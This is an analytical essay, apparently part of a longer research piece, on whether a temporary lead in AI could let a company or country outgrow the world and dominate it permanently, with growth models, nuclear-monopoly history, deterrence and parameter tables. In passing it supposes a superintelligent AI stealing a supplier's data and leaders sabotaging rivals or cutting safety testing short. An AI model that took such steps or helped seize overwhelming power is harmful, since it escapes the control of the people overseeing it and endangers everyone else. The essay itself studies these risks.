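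Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He is unsure whether any country would.

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson puts too much weight on size. In their 2025 exchange, he argued that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it reached superintelligence six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it. By the time larger countries were converting their first factories to make robots, the leader would have large numbers of far better robots. Davidson accepted that this would work if the leader could gain more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of software progress slowing down. But he wasn't confident that factories and robots could multiply that fast.

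He also pointed out that existing companies would have bargaining power, since a company like the chip-machine maker ASML could wait a few months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligent AI to get around this, for example by stealing ASML's data, buying the company or hiring away its staff. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's case was strongest if the leader could sabotage its rivals for years, because ASML would then have nobody else to wait for.

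### Could a single company do it?

A company would coordinate more easily than a country and could refuse any sale that helped its rivals. In Forethought's scenario, the company first gains a temporary monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental work, adjusted for quality, but would still need factories, robots and other physical capital.

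Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual output. A company couldn't buy half of that, so it would have to build capital that builds more capital. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion in that time. The table shows how quickly it would have to double from other starting points, if the rest of the world's capital stayed at $400 trillion.

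| Starting capital | 6 months available | 9 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | every 0.6 months | 0.8 months | 2.3 months |
| $1 trillion | 0.7 months | 1.0 months | 2.8 months |
| $10 trillion | 1.1 months | 1.7 months | 4.5 months |

Starting capital matters less than the time available, because starting with ten times as much reduces the number of doublings needed by only about three. Growth could also start more slowly and speed up. If the pace doubled after every three doublings of capital, the company in Davidson's example could start with a doubling time of 2.4 months.

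Davidson at first thought a company was unlikely to outgrow the world. He estimated that physical capital would double in about a year just after AGI arrived, so $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He now thinks the relevant AI is the much better one that would exist after a burst of rapid software improvement, and that it might design robots that multiply much faster. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, the most plausible scenarios he described had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and an initial doubling time of about a month that kept getting shorter. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of capital, such a company would pass $400 trillion in about four months. He still thought a company would more likely fail to outgrow the world.

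Kokotajlo put the chance between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AI could design and build radically better manufacturing technology in less than three months. Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. Both estimates concern what AI could build if nobody stopped it. A government would have strong reasons to intervene against a company gaining that much industrial power, and the company would have to hold off the government while building factories that everyone could see.

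### What would change each side's mind

People who expect a local takeoff should reconsider if AI does nearly all AI research, performs far above human level, and still improves smoothly while several projects stay close together. This would combine two outcomes that Yudkowsky ruled out in 2008. The evidence against a local takeoff would be especially strong if the followers had much less computing power than the leader, because the leader would have had ample opportunity to pull away.

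Hanson's side should reconsider if one project pulls away from rivals with similar chips and money, particularly because of a discovery the rivals can't reproduce. If the leader's doubling time was getting shorter, it would not be enough to reassure Hanson's side that rivals stayed the same number of months behind.

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree more about factories and access to AI. If companies keep selling models abroad that are nearly as good as their best, and foreign manufacturers use them to copy new products quickly, Kokotajlo should expect less divergence. If the leader keeps its best AI for itself and foreign copies arrive only after the originals are obsolete, Davidson's main doubt would largely disappear.

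The doubling time of robots and factories would be the clearest evidence of whether one company could outgrow the world, but that evidence might come late. A company that started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month would have $8 trillion after three months, or 2% of what the rest of the world had. It would pass the rest of the world less than six months later.

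## Comparing the length of a lead with the time needed to make it permanent

A temporary lead can still settle the long-run outcome if the leader first uses it to gain something that won't erode. To judge whether the leader can do this, we compare the time it needs to make its position permanent (the conversion time) with the time until a rival can stop it. The company in Davidson's example had nine months to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owned.

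A rival may be able to stop the leader well before catching up, because blocking a plan can take less technology than carrying it out. Suppose a leader is nine months ahead and needs seven months to build a missile defence that would make its rival's missiles useless. The rival would be too late if it needed an equally good defence to restore the balance. But if cheap decoys would get its missiles through, and it can build them in five months, the leader's plan fails despite the nine-month lead.

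The length of a lead and the time needed to make it permanent are both very uncertain, so comparing their averages can mislead. Suppose the lead is equally likely to last 3, 6 or 12 months, and making it permanent is equally likely to take 4, 8 or 24 months. The average lead is 7 months and the average time needed is 12, but the lead is long enough in three of the nine combinations.

### Bostrom's comparison of gaps and takeoffs

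In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. He compared the usual gap between rival projects with the length of a takeoff, which is the time AI would need to go from roughly human level to far beyond humanity's combined abilities.

Bostrom estimated the usual gap between competitors from six technologies that both Cold War superpowers wanted. The runner-up was 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb and 60 with missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, but only one to four months behind with satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles. He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will therefore almost certainly finish its takeoff before the next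 one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

Two projects can end up far apart in capability even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff and a leader six months ahead. In his scenario, AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become vastly superhuman. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower's AI doesn't start doing most of the work of improving itself until month 15.

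Six technologies are a small sample, and each superpower was trying hard to match the other, so gaps could be longer where nobody is chasing the leader. It is also unclear how large a gap would be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that no single step in AI capability may be enough, and that a leader might have to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. It cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If so, the leader also needs time to build those weapons.

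### Kokotajlo's argument about a slower takeoff

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead could be decisive even in a gradual takeoff. He started from Christiano's suggestion that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that since that revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could probably have conquered the world, because warships and aircraft became obsolete so quickly. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months, and leads of that length are common.

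Christiano objected that a project that kept its discoveries to itself would fall behind, because once AI is very valuable, projects that sell it can buy far more chips, energy and data. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the booming economy and use the money to fund a secret project.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world normally produces 100 important ideas a year. A three-year lead is then 300 ideas, and a 30-year lead is 3,000. If everyone speeds up tenfold, 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. The leader still needs a lead of 3,000 ideas to dominate, so it must gain another 2,700 that nobody else has. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a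 three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. In the example, such a company would need nine years to collect the missing ideas if progress was 10 times faster than normal, but 11 months if it was 100 times faster. These figures assume that its share stays at 30%, nothing leaks and everyone else publishes. His revised argument therefore depends heavily on secrecy and on how fast the takeoff is.

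### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. It could have tried to make this monopoly permanent by threatening to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme, and doing so if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann supported threatening or launching a first strike.

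The United States could also have traded its nuclear monopoly for a permanent system of control, which it tried to do in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The United States would have given up its bombs, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed punishment for violations. Stalin rejected the plan, since other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

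After that, the United States made little political use of its nuclear monopoly. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as an implied threat, but it supplied the city by airlift and never issued a nuclear ultimatum.

One reason for this restraint was that the arsenal was small. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by quickly using its first few bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

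American planners came closer to the second reader's view. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might also have overrun Western Europe in response. Under most American forecasts, the monopoly would last several more years, so there seemed to be less reason to hurry.

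The 49 months therefore overstate how long the United States had to use its early lead, since it reached 50 bombs only about 14 months before the first Soviet test. But its advantage outlasted that test, because the Soviet Union still had to build an arsenal and the means to deliver it. To judge an AI lead in the same way, we would need to know when the leader could deploy a capability at scale, and when a rival could do enough damage to deter the leader.

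### Buying up chips and hindering rivals

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. It quotes, among others, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". People who hold this view need to explain how the leader would turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

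A leading company might try to make its lead permanent by buying most of the world's AI chips. Forethought suggests that it could outbid its rivals because better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip and impressive demonstrations would attract investors. This would slow rivals, but chips become obsolete, so the company would have to keep outbidding everyone. It also couldn't buy chips that a foreign government reserved for its own developers. Buying chips therefore seems more likely to extend a lead than to make it permanent.

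The leader could also lobby for favourable rules or use cyberattacks to sabotage its rivals. If it could keep this up for years, it would have much more time to make its lead permanent by some other route. But rivals can use sabotage too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state about to fall under a competitor's control would have very strong reasons to sabotage or even bomb the competitor's data centres, and that nobody can currently protect a data centre against a well-resourced state.

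### Claiming resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that a country could use a temporary lead to claim the rest, which could make its dominance permanent. Suppose a leader produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once its technology reaches physical limits, the others can catch up. But if the leader has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it will still have nine times as much energy as everyone else combined, even after they match its technology.

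It is clearer that this route would help a country keep a large share than that it would help one gain it. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the new resources, since other countries would see what was at stake and might resist. It might succeed if the first to arrive could keep others out, or if it could credibly promise to leave other countries alone on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it is hard to see how weaker countries could enforce it against a leader that far ahead.

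The time needed to make a lead permanent is also very uncertain. It depends on how fast rockets and solar collectors can multiply. A six-month lead in software may end before the leader has launched many of them.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear-armed rival can threaten a leader even when far weaker. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States faces firm limits on what it can force Russia to do. He argued that AI won't let a rival completely dominate a country as long as that country can still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

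Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to remove that ability. The leader could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever it launches.

They doubted that AI would make a complete first strike practical. Seawater blocks radar, submarines are very quiet, and a navy can confuse searchers by playing recordings of submarines underwater. One surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile missile launchers, and an AI system has an independent 99% chance of locating each one. The chance that it locates all 110 is only 33%, rising to 90% if the chance for each is 99.9%. Lalwani also questioned whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to be certain.

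Others think AI could help the attacker more. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough AI lead could undermine the threat of retaliation. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think superintelligence could open a window for a disarming strike, with Edward Geist, who expects AI to preserve deterrence by making military deception more effective.

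Much of this disagreement is about time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case relies on rivals having time to respond with countermeasures, and Lalwani said that a fast takeoff could really change the calculation. Rivals can build quieter submarines if the leader's ability to find them improves over ten years, but probably not if it improves over three months.

Davidson argues that a country could make its lead permanent without overcoming deterrence, by outgrowing the others or claiming resources in space. Neither would require it to attack anyone or break international norms. This is a good reply to the claim that a leader must first disarm its rivals. But Davidson deliberately set aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. A nuclear-armed country that expected to become powerless might threaten to use its weapons while the threat still worked.

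### Spending a lead on caution

A leader can also use its lead to slow down. If it is six months ahead, it can spend some of that time testing its models, fixing faults and improving security without losing first place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study AI systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them.

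By 2026, many people inside AI companies wanted to slow down. In July, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he opposed a general pause but proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

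The usual objection to waiting is that a rival would catch up. The AI Futures Project's untested estimate is that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. That is enough time for about four 90-day waits in which all progress stopped. Amodei's proposal should use up less of the lead, since developers could continue other work while they waited.

Whether rivals race may also depend on what the leader does. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Kokotajlo, on a Lawfare podcast, discussed "AI 2040", a plan he and his co-authors wrote for delaying superintelligence. In its scenario, the two countries go further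 and are extremely open with each other about AI research, which reduces the pressure to race.

A leader can't use the same months both to test its models carefully and to make its lead permanent. If it is six months ahead and needs four to make the lead permanent, it has two left for testing. A leader that wants a permanent advantage will therefore be tempted to cut testing short, just when its models are most powerful.

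### Rivals and governments will react

The most common mistake in these comparisons is to assume that the lead stays the same length while the leader acts. Suppose a leader has a 12-month lead and needs eight months to make it permanent. If a rival notices after three months and needs four more to prepare an effective attack on the leader's data centres, the leader has only seven months, one less than it needs. Factories, rockets and missile defences are hard to hide, so a leader that depends on them should expect its rivals to notice.

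It is less clear that a rival would attack. Rendall and colleagues note that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that the United States and China would each be attacking a nuclear power. But they point out that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that China might do the same if it saw an American AI rapidly improving itself. A rival could start a war out of fear even if the leading country had no plan to dominate anyone.

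If the leader is a company close to a decisive advantage, its own government might also nationalise it, tax it heavily or break it up. The company would then lose its advantage, but its country might not. A state that took over the company would have an army and far more money, so a lead too short for the company to make permanent could be long enough for the state.

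## Combining the estimates: parameter values that favour a lasting lead

We can't tell from any single estimate whether a lead will last. The table lists the seven quantities to estimate. Here g is the leader's growth rate.

| Quantity | Favours a lasting lead | Favours erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Current growth rate (g) | fast and rising | slowing, or no faster than the follower's |
| Self-reinforcement (β) | above δ/g, so that even a small lead widens | near zero or negative |
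| Diffusion rate (δ) | below β × g | above β × g |
| Follower's own research | much slower than the leader's was at the same level | as fast or faster |
| Leader's share of inputs | more than half of the total | a small share, with rivals able to pool the rest |
| Cost of isolation | less than the leader gains by stopping copying | more than it gains |
| Conversion time | shorter than the time until a rival can stop the leader | longer |

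To combine them, we first add up the follower's growth from its own research and from copying. With log-gap copying, copying adds δ × ln(R), where R is the ratio between the two levels. We then compare this total with two speeds of the leader's:

- If the follower is growing more slowly than the leader is now, the ratio is widening.
- If the follower is growing more slowly than the leader did at the follower's present level, the lag is growing.

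The lag and the ratio can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose the leader grew by 10% a month when it was at the follower's current level, and has since sped up to 14%. A follower growing by 12% covers in one month what took the leader 1.2 months, so the lag shrinks by about a week each month. But the ratio grows, because the leader is now growing faster than the follower.

Finally, we compare the conversion time with the time until a rival could stop the leader.

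### Ranges for four leaders

A dagger (†) marks an assumed value. The follower's research speed is a percentage of the leader's speed at the same level.

| | Rich country, ordinary growth | US nuclear programme, 1945 | Leading AI lab, late 2026 | Secret lab with automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's growth | 1.5–3% a year† | from 9 bombs to 50 in two years | doubles every 4–5.5 months | doubles every 1–4 months† |
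| β | about 0 | about 0† | 0–0.5† | 0–0.7† |
| δ | 2–8% a year† | unknown, but spying saved 1–2 years | 3–14% a month† | 0–7% a month† |
| Follower's research speed | 50–90%† | 50–100%† | 20–80%† | 20–100%† |
| Leader's share of inputs | 25% of world output | most known high-grade uranium | 5–15% of advanced computing power | 5–50%† |
| Cost of isolation | 2–22% of income | low, because the state paid | most of its revenue† | up to half its computing power† |
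| Conversion time | no known route | 4–5 years† | 1–5 years† | 6–24 months† |

The computing shares come from an older estimate by the AI Futures Project, which gave Google about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%.

### A rich country under ordinary growth

With these ranges, a follower that can copy ends up between 1 and 25 years behind, and the leader's level is between 2% and 110% higher than the follower's. Once the lag and the ratio settle, they no longer change, so the leader can stay ahead for generations without widening its lead. Forethought notes that for one country to outgrow the world, its output would eventually have to double every couple of years. By comparison, doubling takes more than 23 years at 3% growth.

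This conclusion applies only to followers that can use the leader's knowledge. According to Coefficient Giving's figures, the income gap between Britain and Mali has widened fivefold since 1800, though Britain grew only 0.7 percentage points a year faster. A δ near zero can therefore produce a very large gap even when the leader grows slowly.

### The American nuclear lead in 1945

This lead depended on reaching a threshold, so dates are more useful than growth rates. If we assume the United States needed 150 to 300 bombs to dominate the Soviet Union, it reached that range four to five years after its first test, with 170 bombs by mid-1949 and about 300 a year later. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb 49 months after the first American test. Without spying, it would probably have taken 61 to 73 months, and the United States would have had 300 bombs first.

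Theft may therefore have determined whether the monopoly lasted long enough. But that also depends on the assumed number of bombs and on how soon after its first test the Soviet Union could deter an attack.

The Soviet Union lagged the United States by only about four years, but the ratio of their arsenals was very large. In the month of the first Soviet test, the United States had well over 100 bombs and the Soviet Union had almost none.

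An American planner who relied on the forecasts of the time would probably have judged the lead long enough.

### A leading AI lab in late 2026

In December, Raschka found that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed models, while *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks. A competing closed lab may be less than three months behind the leader, which would make the lead less secure.

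The length of the tasks that models can complete gives a rough estimate of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means a ratio of 1.74. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Across the estimated ranges for lag and doubling time, the ratio could be anything from 1.5 to 5.7.

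The next table starts from assumed values within these ranges and changes one of them in each row. The follower is six months behind, and the ratio is 2. The leader is growing by 14% a month, up from 10% when it was at the follower's present level, which implies a β of about 0.5. The follower does research at half the leader's earlier speed, and δ is 7% a month.

| Change | Follower's growth a month | Lag | Ratio |
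|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | about steady | widens |
| Follower's research speed 20% | 6.9% | grows | widens |
| Follower's research speed 80% | 12.9% | shrinks | widens |
| Follower's research speed 100% | 14.9% | shrinks | narrows |
| δ of 3% | 7.1% | grows | widens |
| δ of 14% | 14.7% | shrinks | narrows |
| β of 0, so the leader still grows by 10% | 9.9% | about steady | about steady |
| Leader now grows by 9% | 9.9% | about steady | narrows |
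| Leader now grows by 21% | 9.9% | about steady | widens |

To reverse the widening, the follower would have to nearly double either its research or its copying. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, matching half the leader's earlier speed requires a quarter of the computing power the leader had then, and stopping the ratio from widening would require about 84%. This would be a large change, since DeepSeek has perhaps a tenth to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power by the older estimate.

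A smaller error in the estimate of the leader's growth would also reverse the conclusion. Lifland and colleagues report that METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If twice the historical rate means 14% a month, that range runs from 9% to 21%. At 9%, the ratio would already be narrowing.

None of these changes is likely to make the lead permanent. At a steady lag, the follower reaches the leader's present level in six months. Even if all copying stopped, the follower would reach it through its own research in about 12 months. The assumed conversion time is one to five years, so to convert its lead in time, the leader would need both a complete end to copying and the shortest conversion time in that range. A conversion time below six months would be enough by itself to make a permanent lead likely, provided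 that rivals couldn't block the leader sooner.

### A secret lab with automated research

Now suppose a lab has automated its research, sells nothing and publishes nothing. It is growing by 40% a month, up from 20% when it was at its follower's present level. It is five months ahead, with a ratio of 4, and β is again 0.5. The follower does research at half the lab's earlier speed. δ is 2% a month, because information leaks only through theft, departing staff and rumours. All of these values are assumed.

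| Change | Follower's growth a month | Lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | grows | widens |
| Follower's research speed 100% | 22.8% | shrinks | widens |
| Follower's research speed 200% | 42.8% | shrinks | narrows |
| δ of 7% | 19.7% | about steady | widens |
| δ of 22% | 40.5% | shrinks | narrows |
| β of 0, so the lab still grows by 20% | 12.8% | grows | widens |
| Lab slows to 10% | 12.8% | grows | narrows |

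This lead can withstand larger errors in the estimates than the public lab's can. The ratio would keep growing even if knowledge leaked from this lab as fast as it does from the public one. δ seems very unlikely to reach 22% without repeated theft of the lab's best models.

The lab's share of inputs could matter more than leaks. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, rivals that pooled four times the lab's research computing power could do research at twice the lab's earlier speed, and the ratio would narrow. If the lab has 15% of the world's advanced computing power, everyone else has almost six times as much. They are unlikely to pool all of it, but a group of governments that feared the lab might pool enough.

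The lead would also narrow if the lab's research hit a limit. In the last row, the lab slows to 10% a month while the follower grows by 12.8%. The lag still grows, because the follower is growing more slowly than the lab did at the same level. Someone who watched only the lag would therefore miss that the lead had begun to shrink.

Whether the lead becomes permanent depends mostly on the conversion time, which is how long the lab would take to turn research into factories or weapons. The follower would need about ten months to reach the lab's present level through its own research, and somewhat less with leaks, so a conversion time of six months is short enough but 12 months is too long. The estimate of the conversion time is far less certain than the direction of the ratio, because nobody has seen how fast such a lab could make this conversion.

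Both tables show whether a lead is growing or shrinking at one moment. If nothing slowed growth, the public lab's level in the equations would become infinite in 14 months and the secret lab's in five, so the growth rates in the tables can't continue for long.

### How the estimates move together

Changing one estimate at a time shows which ones matter, but several of them are linked. The follower's research speed and δ must together explain how fast the follower has been growing. If the public lab's follower grows by 10% a month, a research speed of 20% implies a δ of 11.5%, and a research speed of 80% implies a δ of 2.9%. Using the highest value in each range gives growth of almost 18% a month, which is inconsistent with a steady lag.

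The follower's split between research and copying matters most if the leader pauses. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up if copying supplies 81% of its initial progress, but only 7.6 months if copying supplies 41%.

Secrecy lowers δ but makes research harder to fund. Suppose the public lab stops selling its models and this halves δ to 3.5%. The follower's growth then falls by 2.4 percentage points a month. With square-root returns, the lab's own growth falls by the same amount if it loses 32% of its research computing power. Secrecy therefore helps the lab keep its lead only if the lab loses less than about a third of that computing power as a result. The threshold is lower still if its customers move to a rival and fund the rival's research.

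A secret lab also can't learn from customers, even if a government replaces its lost revenue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead of open-weight models by training directly on user feedback.

Selling access raises both revenue and leakage, and the balance between them depends on competition. Forethought points out that a single seller could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, while competing sellers might leave most of the gains to their customers. A monopolist would therefore have more money for research at the same level of leakage. Forethought also asks whether American companies could instruct their AIs not to help foreign firms copy new technologies. That would reduce the leakage from sales, though customers might switch to a model without the restriction.

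The leader's share of inputs and the follower's research are linked too. If the leader buys chips that the follower would have bought, the leader's research speeds up and the follower's slows down. The opposite happens if the leader isolates itself and loses suppliers to its rivals.

### Errors that spoil the judgement

A common error is to extrapolate a lag even after the conditions that produced it have changed. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) notes that most economies grew at similarly slow rates for centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who extended that trend would have missed the divergence that followed. Dborin's forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026 was wrong in the opposite direction.

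Mozilla's figures could lead to the same mistake. They give a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones, so by simple extrapolation the gap would close in about 11 months. A forecast is suspect if the follower keeps its full speed as it catches up, because it would have less and less left to copy. It is also suspect if the trend behind it changes a lot when we drop the earliest or latest data.

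A change of regime can also be hard to see at first. Burtsev shows that when AI research has just become self-amplifying, it may look like ordinary acceleration, and that more computing power can produce rapid growth without self-amplification. A better sign of a new regime is that, over several development cycles, each improvement in AI makes the next one easier to find.

Another error is to count a capability as part of the leader's advantage when followers can rent it or download it in an open-weight release. For example, Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Followers could therefore do that kind of hacking too, even though better closed models existed.

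Metrics with a maximum score make a lead look smaller than it is. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so two models that score 98% and 99% on a test could differ about 90-fold in training compute. Signs of this distortion are that both scores are near the maximum, or that the gap in points shrinks while the ratio of the error rates doesn't.

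Harder tests can reveal a gap that easier ones miss. In Mozilla's comparison, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of computer tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. On expert-graded professional work, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. If the leader's advantage depends on that kind of work, the near-tie on computer tasks is weak evidence about how long the lead will last.
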